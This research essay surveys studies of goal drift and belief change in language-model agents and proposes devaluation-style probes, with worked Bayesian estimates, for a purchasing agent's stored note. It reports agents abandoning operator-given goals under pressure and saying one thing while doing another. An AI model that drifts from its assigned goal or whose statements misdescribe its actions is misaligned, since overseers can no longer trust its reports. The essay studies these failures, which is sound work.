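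An agent can state its goal correctly and still fail to act on it. Arike and colleagues asked each agent to state its goal at the end of a run that combined pressure with a change of goal, and a language model classified the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named the wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of runs. These answers agreed well with how much each model had drifted. But some of the newer agents that took over GPT-4o mini's work named the right goal and still traded badly.

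*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured statements and actions separately. The researchers asked models for their views, gave them an activity and then asked again. In one activity, two models debated a moral dilemma or whether to answer a risky request. In another, a model read long political texts. To measure actions, they gave the model a task in which its choice of tool implied a view. For example, a model that had argued for veganism might have to choose a restaurant. The table shows the percentage of cases in which statements and actions changed.

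| Model | Debate: statements | Debate: actions | Reading: statements | Reading: actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0% | 25.6% |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2% | 23.3% |

After a debate, GPT-5 changed its statements more often than its actions, while Claude 4 Sonnet changed its actions more often. After reading, Gemini 2.5 Pro's actions changed about twice as often as its statements. Anyone who relied on what Claude or Gemini said would therefore have underestimated how much their behaviour had changed. In conversations where one model tried to persuade another, statements changed in the early rounds, but actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer.

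Geng and colleagues describe all of these as changes in belief, but a view on whether gun control deserves support could just as well express a preference. To test whether the political changes came from particular information, they removed up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each question. The changes didn't consistently become smaller. This makes it less likely that the models were responding to specific facts about gun control, for example, and more likely that a text's general outlook influenced them. But the method for finding related sentences was rough and could have missed relevant arguments.

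The models answered the second set of questions right after the debate or reading, with that text still in their context. Geng and colleagues didn't measure how long the changes lasted. In a new conversation without the text, the models would give their original range of answers again, for the same reason that deleting every note restores an agent's original behaviour.

### Agents that rewrite their own boundaries

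In *MICROVERSE*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied changes that agents chose to write down. They placed 25 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated desert where agents that ran out of water died. Each agent had a fixed profile of its values, goals and moral boundaries, and a copy that it could revise only after recording enough memories that it rated as important.

Across nine runs, the agents added 111 boundaries, 27 of them about self-deception. One agent wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy". Ng and colleagues warn against reading such sentences as signs of a new commitment to honesty, because a revised profile doesn't by itself show that the model has acquired a lasting value or that its actions have changed. The software showed agents their original and current profiles together and prompted them to say whether they had changed, which may have encouraged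 them to describe moral growth. The model's training may also make such language more likely.

Hale, a water trader whose original profile described him as "constitutionally allergic to charity", made the most extensive revisions, changing his profile five times in one run. He distinguished really changing from merely reorganising what he was doing, and finally described himself as "capable of self-deception". He never completed a trade in that run. He also lived unusually long in it; in six of the other eight runs, he died before he could reflect.

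Counting revisions can also mislead. In one run at the lowest of three water costs, where only three of the 25 agents survived, agents with ruthless profiles gained nine more boundaries than they lost. After the researchers merged close paraphrases and sorted the rest by content, the net gain in boundaries that protected other people was only one. In separate, shorter runs, they varied how much an agent had to remember before it could reflect. Five of 25 agents revised their profiles at the lowest threshold, two at the middle one and one at the highest. With so few revisions, the count depends mainly on how often the software gave agents a chance to revise.

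The simulation doesn't force agents to respect their boundaries, so an agent can write that it will never steal and then steal. Because the software records every action and profile, researchers could check whether a new boundary predicts what the agent does next. Ng and colleagues leave this to future work.

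## Experiments that could tell a new goal from a belief, a routine or obedience

A rat that presses a lever for food raises much the same question as an agent that keeps ordering from supplier B. The rat may press because it wants the food and expects pressing to produce it, or because seeing the lever now triggers the movement. To find out which, psychologists make the food less valuable to the rat and see whether it presses less.

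### Outcome devaluation in rats

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and also gave them a second type that did not depend on pressing. They then gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for and a control group an aversion to the free food. A common method is to pair the food with an injection that makes the rat ill (Bouton, 2021, *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*). Both groups could then press the lever again, but pressing no longer produced anything. The rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the control group.

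Both groups had acquired an aversion, so a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The rats that pressed less must have stored some connection between the lever and that particular food.

The researchers withheld the food during the test because a rat that still received it could learn on the spot that pressing now led to something nasty. *Stimulus control of habits* describes an experiment in which rats with an aversion to the pellets pressed the lever as much as rats without one when it delivered nothing, but pressed less once the pellets came back.

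Psychologists call such pressing a habit, the animal counterpart of a routine. Repetition alone doesn't always produce one. Rats that can press at any time may form a habit after about 360 rewards. But in an experiment that Bouton describes, rats could earn food only while a 30-second tone was playing, and after 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewards they still pressed less when the food lost its value. Only about half of the tones had brought food. When every tone did, the rats formed a habit. Bouton suspects that animals pay less attention to what they are doing once the result is predictable.

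Devaluation tests whether an action depends on wanting its outcome. An action can also depend on a belief about what it causes. *GOALIATH* summarises Heyes and Dickinson's proposal that an action counts as goal-directed only if the animal shows evidence of both the belief and the desire. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a test of the belief called contingency degradation, in which researchers start giving the animal the food whether or not it presses. The food is as good as before, but pressing no longer affects whether it arrives, and an animal that has kept track of this presses less.

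### A version for language-model agents

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) proposes an outcome devaluation experiment on language-model agents to compare two theories of compulsive behaviour, in which a person repeats an action despite its unwanted consequences. In an experiment by Gillan and colleagues, patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept responding for worthless outcomes more often than healthy people did. One theory is that the patients had too weak a grasp of which response earned which outcome, and the other is that their habits were too strong.

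In the proposed experiment, an agent earns rewards for responding to cues. One copy trains briefly and an identical copy trains at length. The researchers then make one outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without announcing it or by telling the agent, and test both copies without feedback. If habit causes an agent to keep responding, only the copy with long training should do so, and it should still correctly report what each response used to earn. If the cause is that the agent learned poorly which response earns which outcome, both copies should keep responding and both should do badly when asked about those outcomes.

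Schulz and Scheuber warn that the agent's behaviour alone "constrains little", because a simple task can be solved in many ways. They would rely mainly on then switching off the part of the network that links a cue directly to a response. If the agent stops working for the worthless outcome, it had been working out of habit. This test requires researchers to distinguish that part from the rest of the network, which Schulz and Scheuber accept won't be possible in some agents.

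Their agent learns through changes to its weights, so the experiment needs adapting for an agent that learns only through notes. The nearest equivalent to long or short training on supplier B is to vary how many records of earlier orders from B are in the agent's memory. To lower the value of fast delivery, a researcher has to put something in the context from which the agent can work out that speed no longer matters, because she can't do it silently by changing a reward.

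One of Schulz and Scheuber's controls does not apply to agents with stored notes. They would give an untrained copy, which they call a told copy, a written account of the training to check whether training has done anything that reading could not. An agent with a stored note is already in the told copy's position, because everything it knows about earlier episodes comes from reading.

### Four probes for the supplier note

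The purchasing agent's note "Order parts from supplier B" can work as a belief about means, a goal, a routine or a presumed order from the operator. In a hypothetical experiment, the agent has the note in its context and instructions to keep the assembly line supplied, put speed of delivery first and choose the cheaper supplier when speed doesn't matter. A researcher then runs four probes, each of which changes the circumstances in a different way.

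In the first probe, a stock report shows enough parts for six months, and A is cheaper than B. This corresponds to devaluation, because fast delivery now has no value. In the second, new figures show that A delivers in two days and B in nine. Speed still matters, but ordering from B no longer secures it, which is closer to contingency degradation.

In the third probe, B's ordering portal is closed. B still accepts orders through a distributor, but this costs more and takes longer than ordering from A. In the fourth, the operator says she has no preference between suppliers. A is slightly cheaper, and the agent receives no delivery figures.

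| Probe | Means-belief | Goal | Routine | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Speed stops mattering, A is cheaper | Leave B | Stay with B | Stay with B | Stay with B |
| 2. B proves slower than A | Leave B | Stay with B | Stay with B | Stay with B |
| 3. B's portal closes, a slow and costly route remains | No detour | Detour | No detour | Detour |
| 4. Operator has no preference | Stay with B | Stay with B | Stay with B | Leave B |

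An agent that merely believes B is fastest has no reason to order from B once speed is worthless or the figures show that A is faster. It also has no reason to use a distributor that takes longer than A. In the fourth probe it should keep ordering from B, because the operator has said nothing about speed and the agent still believes B is the fastest.

An agent that wants B to get the business should stay with B throughout and take the detour. It is free to do so because the operator has no preference. She shouldn't forbid orders from B in this probe, because an agent with its own goal might still obey the ban, and the result would then look like compliance.

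An agent following a routine responds to the familiar request and the familiar sentence by ordering through the familiar portal. It should do this in every probe except the third, where the portal is gone. A compliant agent should stay with B in the first two probes because it assumes the operator has some other reason for wanting B. It should accept the detour on the same assumption, and drop B when the operator corrects it.

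These predictions could fail because the note doesn't state why B was the better choice. An agent might assume that B was better in quality or reliability, and it would then stay with B in the first two probes even though it had taken only a belief about means from the note. The researcher can prevent this by including figures for price, quality and reliability as well as speed.

*Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) explains why the agent needs such figures. Some learning systems keep a model of where each action leads and what each result is worth. If a route is blocked or a result changes in value, they can update that part of the model and work out a new plan. Other systems store only the answers to earlier calculations, and need much more new experience to adjust when something changes. The note about B is a stored answer of this kind. The agent can replace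 it with a better answer only if the episode contains the information needed to redo the calculation. Without that information, the agent would stay with B, so a belief would look like a routine.

A routine may also be broader or more fragile than the table implies. An agent whose routine is to place an order with B by any available means will take the detour. Bouton reports that habits depend more on their surroundings than goal-directed actions do, and that a change of surroundings or an unexpected reward can restore goal-directed behaviour in rats. An unusual message from the operator might likewise make an agent reconsider an order it would otherwise place automatically. The episodes should therefore look as ordinary as possible apart from the one change.

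Each probe needs a fresh episode, with the same note and no record of the other probes. Otherwise the agent could learn in the second probe that B is slow and use this in the third. As in the tests on rats, each episode should end when the agent places the order, before it sees how the delivery went.

### Calculating the result

Compliance predicts that the agent will stay with B in the first two probes, take the detour in the third and leave B in the fourth. How strongly this result would favour compliance depends on how reliably each kind of agent does what the table predicts.

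We assume that the four readings are equally likely beforehand, that an agent gives the predicted response to any probe with probability 0.9, and that the probes are independent, so an unexpected response to one doesn't make an unexpected response to another more likely. Nobody has measured the 0.9. The probability of the whole result under a reading is then the product of four numbers, 0.9 for each response the reading predicted and 0.1 for each it didn't.

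| Reading | Probe 1 | Probe 2 | Probe 3 | Probe 4 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6561 |
| Goal | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0729 |
| Routine | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0081 |
| Means-belief | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |

Because the readings started out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives each a final probability equal to its product divided by the sum of all four, which is 0.7372. For compliance this is

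0.6561 / 0.7372 ≈ 0.89

The goal reading gets 0.10, the routine 0.01 and the means-belief about 0.0001.

The first three probes don't separate compliance from a goal, because both predict the same responses. Only the fourth does, and it makes compliance nine times as likely as a goal. If the agent misread that one message, the conclusion would be wrong, so it would be sensible to repeat the fourth probe with differently worded messages. Running the same message a hundred times would show how consistently the agent responds, but the agent could misunderstand it the same way every time.

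The result also weakens quickly if the agents are less predictable. With 0.7 instead of 0.9, the products are 0.2401, 0.1029, 0.0441 and 0.0081, and the probability of compliance falls to 0.61.

### When two readings are true at once

An agent may believe that B is fastest and also presume that the operator wants B. In the first two probes, the belief no longer supports choosing B, but the presumption does, so the agent stays with B. In the third, the presumption leads it to take the detour. In the fourth, the operator removes the presumption, but the agent still believes that B is fastest, so it stays with B. An agent that wanted B to get the business would respond the same way in all four probes.

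If the researcher considered only the four original readings, she would give the goal a probability of 0.82 after this result. The mixed reading fits the result equally well, so if she added it with the same starting probability as the others, it and the goal would each end up at about 0.45. She could therefore mistake an ordinary combination of a belief and a wish to obey for a new goal.

Combining two of the changes solves this problem. In a fifth probe, the delivery figures show that B is slower and the operator says she has no preference. The mixed agent then has no reason to order from B, but an agent that wants business for B still does. If the agent keeps ordering from B, the probability of the goal rises from 0.45 to 0.81 under the same assumptions. Most of the remaining probability is split between the mixture and a routine.

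Other mixtures of these causes would need other combinations of tests. An agent with a weak preference for giving B business might stay with B when the extra cost is small and leave when it is large. Testing at only one price would then be misleading, so the researcher would have to vary the price to find the point at which the agent leaves.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) describes a test that could separate a goal from compliance without any message about the operator's wishes. Under this test, an agent intends an outcome if it changes its behaviour once something else guarantees that outcome. In one trial, the prompt gave GPT-4 the aim of making a user say "banana". When the user was going to say it anyway, GPT-4 did something else. In another, the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and GPT-4 stopped trying to get the user to say "monkey" once the user had said it.

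For the supplier note, the researcher could add that another customer has bought everything B can produce this year and will sell some of the parts to the agent's factory at a higher price. B's sales would then be the same whatever the agent did. An agent that wanted B to do well would have no reason to pay the higher price, but an agent that thought the operator wanted B's parts still might. The paper acknowledges that changing the prompt to guarantee an outcome may subtly change what the model is trying to do, for instance how it weighs being helpful against avoiding harm. The same could happen in any of the four probes, because each adds text.

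### Controls

The probes show how an agent behaves with the note in its context. Measuring how much of that behaviour the note caused requires several comparisons, each of which reruns all the probes with one thing changed.

| Control | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|
| No note | How often the agent would order from B anyway |
| Neutral note of equal length | Whether any extra text has the same effect |
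| Raw transcript of the first week | Whether the condensed note does more than the experience behind it |
| Same words as a system instruction | Whether the agent treats the note as it would treat an order |
| Reworded note | Whether the effect depends on the imperative form |

The run without a note matters most. In the third probe, an agent might use B's distributor because it prefers to spread orders among suppliers. If it does so in 40 of 100 runs without the note and 45 of 100 with it, using the distributor is little evidence that the note had any effect.

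A neutral note on an unrelated subject, such as naming invoice files, would show whether the mere presence of a memory file matters. It would also test the effect of length, though length explained little of the change in the tests with harmful requests.

The transcript gives the agent the delivery dates from which it first concluded that B was better. If the agent leaves B in the first two probes when it has the transcript but stays when it has the note, it probably stays because the note leaves out the reason. Schulz and Scheuber describe an experiment showing that the way people receive information can matter. Olsson and Phelps made people afraid of a face by giving them shocks, letting them watch someone else receive shocks, or telling them that shocks would follow. All three groups reacted the same way when they could see the face. When it appeared too briefly to see consciously, the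 people who had only been told did not react. Agents with the note and agents with the transcript might likewise behave the same way in ordinary weeks and differ only in the probes.

An experimenter can test for obedience by moving the note's words into the system prompt, which makes them a real instruction, and comparing how the agent behaves in the two cases. If it behaves the same way in both, and stops favouring B when the operator says she has no preference, that is evidence that it was obeying the note. The comparison is less informative if the agent keeps favouring B in both cases, because an instruction can also give an agent a goal.

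The researcher could reword the note as "Supplier B delivered within two days last week", which keeps the evidence and drops the directive, or as "This team orders parts from supplier B", which presents the directive as a description. An agent looking for information about speed should respond best to the first version. An agent looking for signs of what the operator wants might follow the second more closely than the original note.

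Schulz and Scheuber also recommend giving the text that the agent reads to models from other developers and asking them to predict what the agent will do. They tried this on a published experiment in which GPT-4 had given more anxious answers after reading about traumatic events. Three models correctly predicted both the rise in the anxiety score and its fall after a relaxation text. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether GPT-4 had been in an anxious state or had continued the text as human writing typically would. Researchers could use such forecasts to find probes whose results are hard to guess from the text alone. However, a correct forecast that an agent with the note will stay with B doesn't show that the agent lacks a goal.

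Scoring also needs care. In *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026), the model chooses one of six actions, and software compares the choice with a target that the researchers fixed beforehand and kept out of the prompt. The model's explanation doesn't affect the score, which is useful because an agent can cite speed, loyalty or policy to explain an order from B, whatever the actual cause. One of the six actions is to put off the decision, and the purchasing agent should have a similar option. A compliant agent might reasonably ask the operator before taking the detour, and counting that as "no detour" would make compliance look like a routine.

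Scoring a single order may also not be enough. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) follows the effect of a conflicting memory through a whole run, in three stages called entry, propagation and recovery. It found that models acted on such memories at similar rates, but that stronger agents suffered more damage in absolute terms. It uses "compliance" to mean acting on a retrieved memory for any reason, so its rates would include actions that come from beliefs, goals and routines as well as from obedience. The three stages could still help in the third probe, where an agent may begin the detour and then give it up when it sees the price.

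### Measuring what the agent believes

Besides inferring the agent's belief from its orders, a researcher could measure the belief separately. If the note makes the agent much more confident that B is fast, that supports the means-belief reading. If the agent orders from B even though its confidence stays low, something other than that belief must explain the orders.

Smolin and Wilder developed a suitable method when they tested whether beliefs attributed to language models predict new choices. They gave models 500 cases in each of three fields. The models had to judge whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment would score higher. The researchers asked 16 questions about each case. Three were about how likely something was, each worded differently, and thirteen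 required a decision, such as whether to accept a bet on it.

They then looked for a single number z, between 0 and 1, that could account for a model's answers to all 16 questions about a case. They interpret z as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula is

logit Pr(yes | z) = α + β · logit(z)

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p / (1 − p), which turns a probability into odds on a scale without limits. The number β shows how strongly the decision depends on the belief. Together, α and β determine the threshold, the degree of belief at which the model is as likely to say yes as no. The formula allows a model to be inconsistent from one answer to the next, but requires it to say yes more often as its belief grows stronger.

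To test the method, Smolin and Wilder inferred z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Using two hidden numbers instead of one didn't detectably improve the predictions, so a single degree of belief was enough. For the best models, just asking for a probability gave more than 90% of the predictive power of all the answers together.

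A researcher could apply this to the purchasing agent by letting z be its belief that B will deliver sooner than A. A note that worked as a means-belief should raise z without changing the threshold for ordering from B. A note that worked through a goal, a routine or compliance could lower the threshold without changing z. For example, if β is 1, raising α from 0 to 1.39 lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2. The agent would then order from B half the time when it thought there was only a 20% chance that B would deliver sooner.

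This experiment would distinguish a belief from a new goal, a routine or obedience, but it couldn't tell those three apart. The researcher would also have to ask about the belief in a separate copy of the episode, since the question might prompt the agent to compare the suppliers.

Smolin and Wilder found that the wording of a question changed the thresholds of weaker models but had little effect on the strongest one. The weaker models often needed more confidence to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described in other terms. A change in the threshold could therefore come from the wording of the task, unless the wording is the same with and without the note.

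In their experiment with separate continuations of a model's reasoning, about half of the variation in the model's answers about a case came from which piece of reasoning it was continuing. In the probes, two episodes of the purchasing agent could likewise start from the same note and come to treat it differently. If the agent leaves B in 60 of 100 runs of the fourth probe, it may have taken the note as an order in some runs and as advice about speed in others. An average over the runs would not show this difference.

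The method has so far covered single decisions about unknowns with two possible values. Ordering parts every week involves longer plans, which Smolin and Wilder leave to future work. They also measured beliefs rather than goals, so their success doesn't show that a similar method could find a goal.

### The gap between belief and action

Okcu and colleagues, whose agent moved around a grid to find a key, a door and a goal, tried to measure beliefs and preferences together. Their main measure, the belief-action gap, is the amount of value an agent gives up by not choosing the best action according to its own beliefs:

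R = max E[g | a′] − E[g | a]

Here a is the action the agent took, a′ ranges over the actions it could have taken, and g is the value the agent places on the result. E is the average over the situations the agent might be in, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is.

Suppose the purchasing agent thinks there is an 80% chance that A is faster, and values a fast delivery at 1 and a slow one at 0. Ordering from A then has an expected value of 0.8, and ordering from B has an expected value of 0.2. If the agent orders from B, the gap between its choice and the better one is 0.6. The agent had the information it needed but did not act on it, which points to a routine or some other failure.

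If the agent wants B to get the business, an order from B is worth 1 to it however long the delivery takes, and the gap is zero. The researcher can't tell whether the agent failed to act on its beliefs or successfully pursued another goal unless she already knows what it values.

This was the weakest part of the experiment, because the preferences that Okcu and colleagues inferred predicted the agent's moves poorly. The same method predicted the moves of a program that planned optimally substantially better, so the agent's choices seem to have been harder to explain by a simple set of preferences. The method also valued each move only by the square it led to next, whereas the agent in the third supplier probe has to accept a worse next step to get a later result.

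With those estimates, reasoning reduced the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268. Over the same interval, the accuracy of reading the agent's exact position from its internal activity fell from 34.8% to 13.1%. Reasoning seems to have helped the agent act on what it knew without giving it more precise knowledge of where it was.

Okcu and colleagues also stopped the agent at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move. Of 682 cases where its preferred move changed, only 14 involved a change in whether one of its reports about the grid was correct. So if the purchasing agent changes its order after reading a note, its beliefs about the suppliers may have stayed the same. Its goals may have stayed the same too, since the grid agent had the same goal each time its preferred move changed.

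The researchers could also change the agent's preferred move by adding one sentence to its reasoning, stating that its second choice was correct. When the agent had given its first choice a probability below 0.7, it switched every time. When the probability was 0.95 or more, it switched 62.5% of the time, and a neutral sentence changed its choice in only 9.6% of cases. A sentence inside the agent's own reasoning probably has more influence than a note from an earlier week. Even so, if the note about B changes the orders, that result alone shows only that the agent is open to suggestion.

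### Tests of goal-directedness

Other researchers have measured how well agents pursue a goal that someone has given them. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They compare an agent's performance with what it could achieve if it used its abilities fully:

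GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result with these abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means the agent did as well as its abilities allowed, and 0 means it did no better than chance. The researchers estimated those abilities by testing each part of a task separately. Most of the models they tested, which date from 2024 and early 2025, scored below 1 on tasks with toy blocks. For example, models took fewer measurements of a block when measuring was the first step of building a tower than when it was the whole task. Telling them to try harder helped only somewhat.

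Dividing by ability would improve the third supplier probe, because an agent that fails to order through the distributor may not want to or may not know how. Suppose agents reach B through the distributor in 5% of runs when they act at random, 60% when the operator explicitly tells them to, and 49% when they have only the note. The score is (49 − 5) / (60 − 5) = 0.8, which shows strong pursuit of B even though agents with only the note failed in about half of their runs.

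The formula measures how far an agent pursues a goal but not whose goal it is, so the score would be the same if the agent was pursuing B to please the operator. Everitt and colleagues also measured persistence by counting how many times a model chose to measure a block again. They caution that a model can get stuck repeating the same output, so the count doesn't distinguish habit from deliberate effort.

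*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a devaluation test. It used the same model as Okcu and colleagues, in a similar grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door, making the key useless. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key.

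In a third grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The agent picked up this key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal 71.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% in an otherwise identical grid without the key.

The key is like supplier B once speed has stopped mattering. It was once useful for getting something else, or looks like things that usually are, and the agent sometimes collects it even when it serves no purpose. The agent might do this out of routine, because it mistakenly believes there is a door somewhere, or because it took the explanation of keys in its instructions as a hint to collect them. Wanting keys for their own sake is the least likely explanation, because an agent that wanted them would presumably have collected the useless key in more than 17% of runs when nothing stopped it.

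The grid without a door tests only whether the agent picks up a key it has no use for. To narrow down the explanations, the researchers could add the other supplier probes by stating that no door exists, putting the key behind a long detour, or saying that nobody minds whether the agent collects it. Arghal and colleagues instead examined the model's internal activity to find what it represented about the grid and its plans. They could recover a rough map that included the positions of the agent and the goal, and the agent's moves broadly fitted that map. They conclude that behavioural tests need to be combined with this kind of examination, partly because an agent that fails a test may have the goal but lack the ability.
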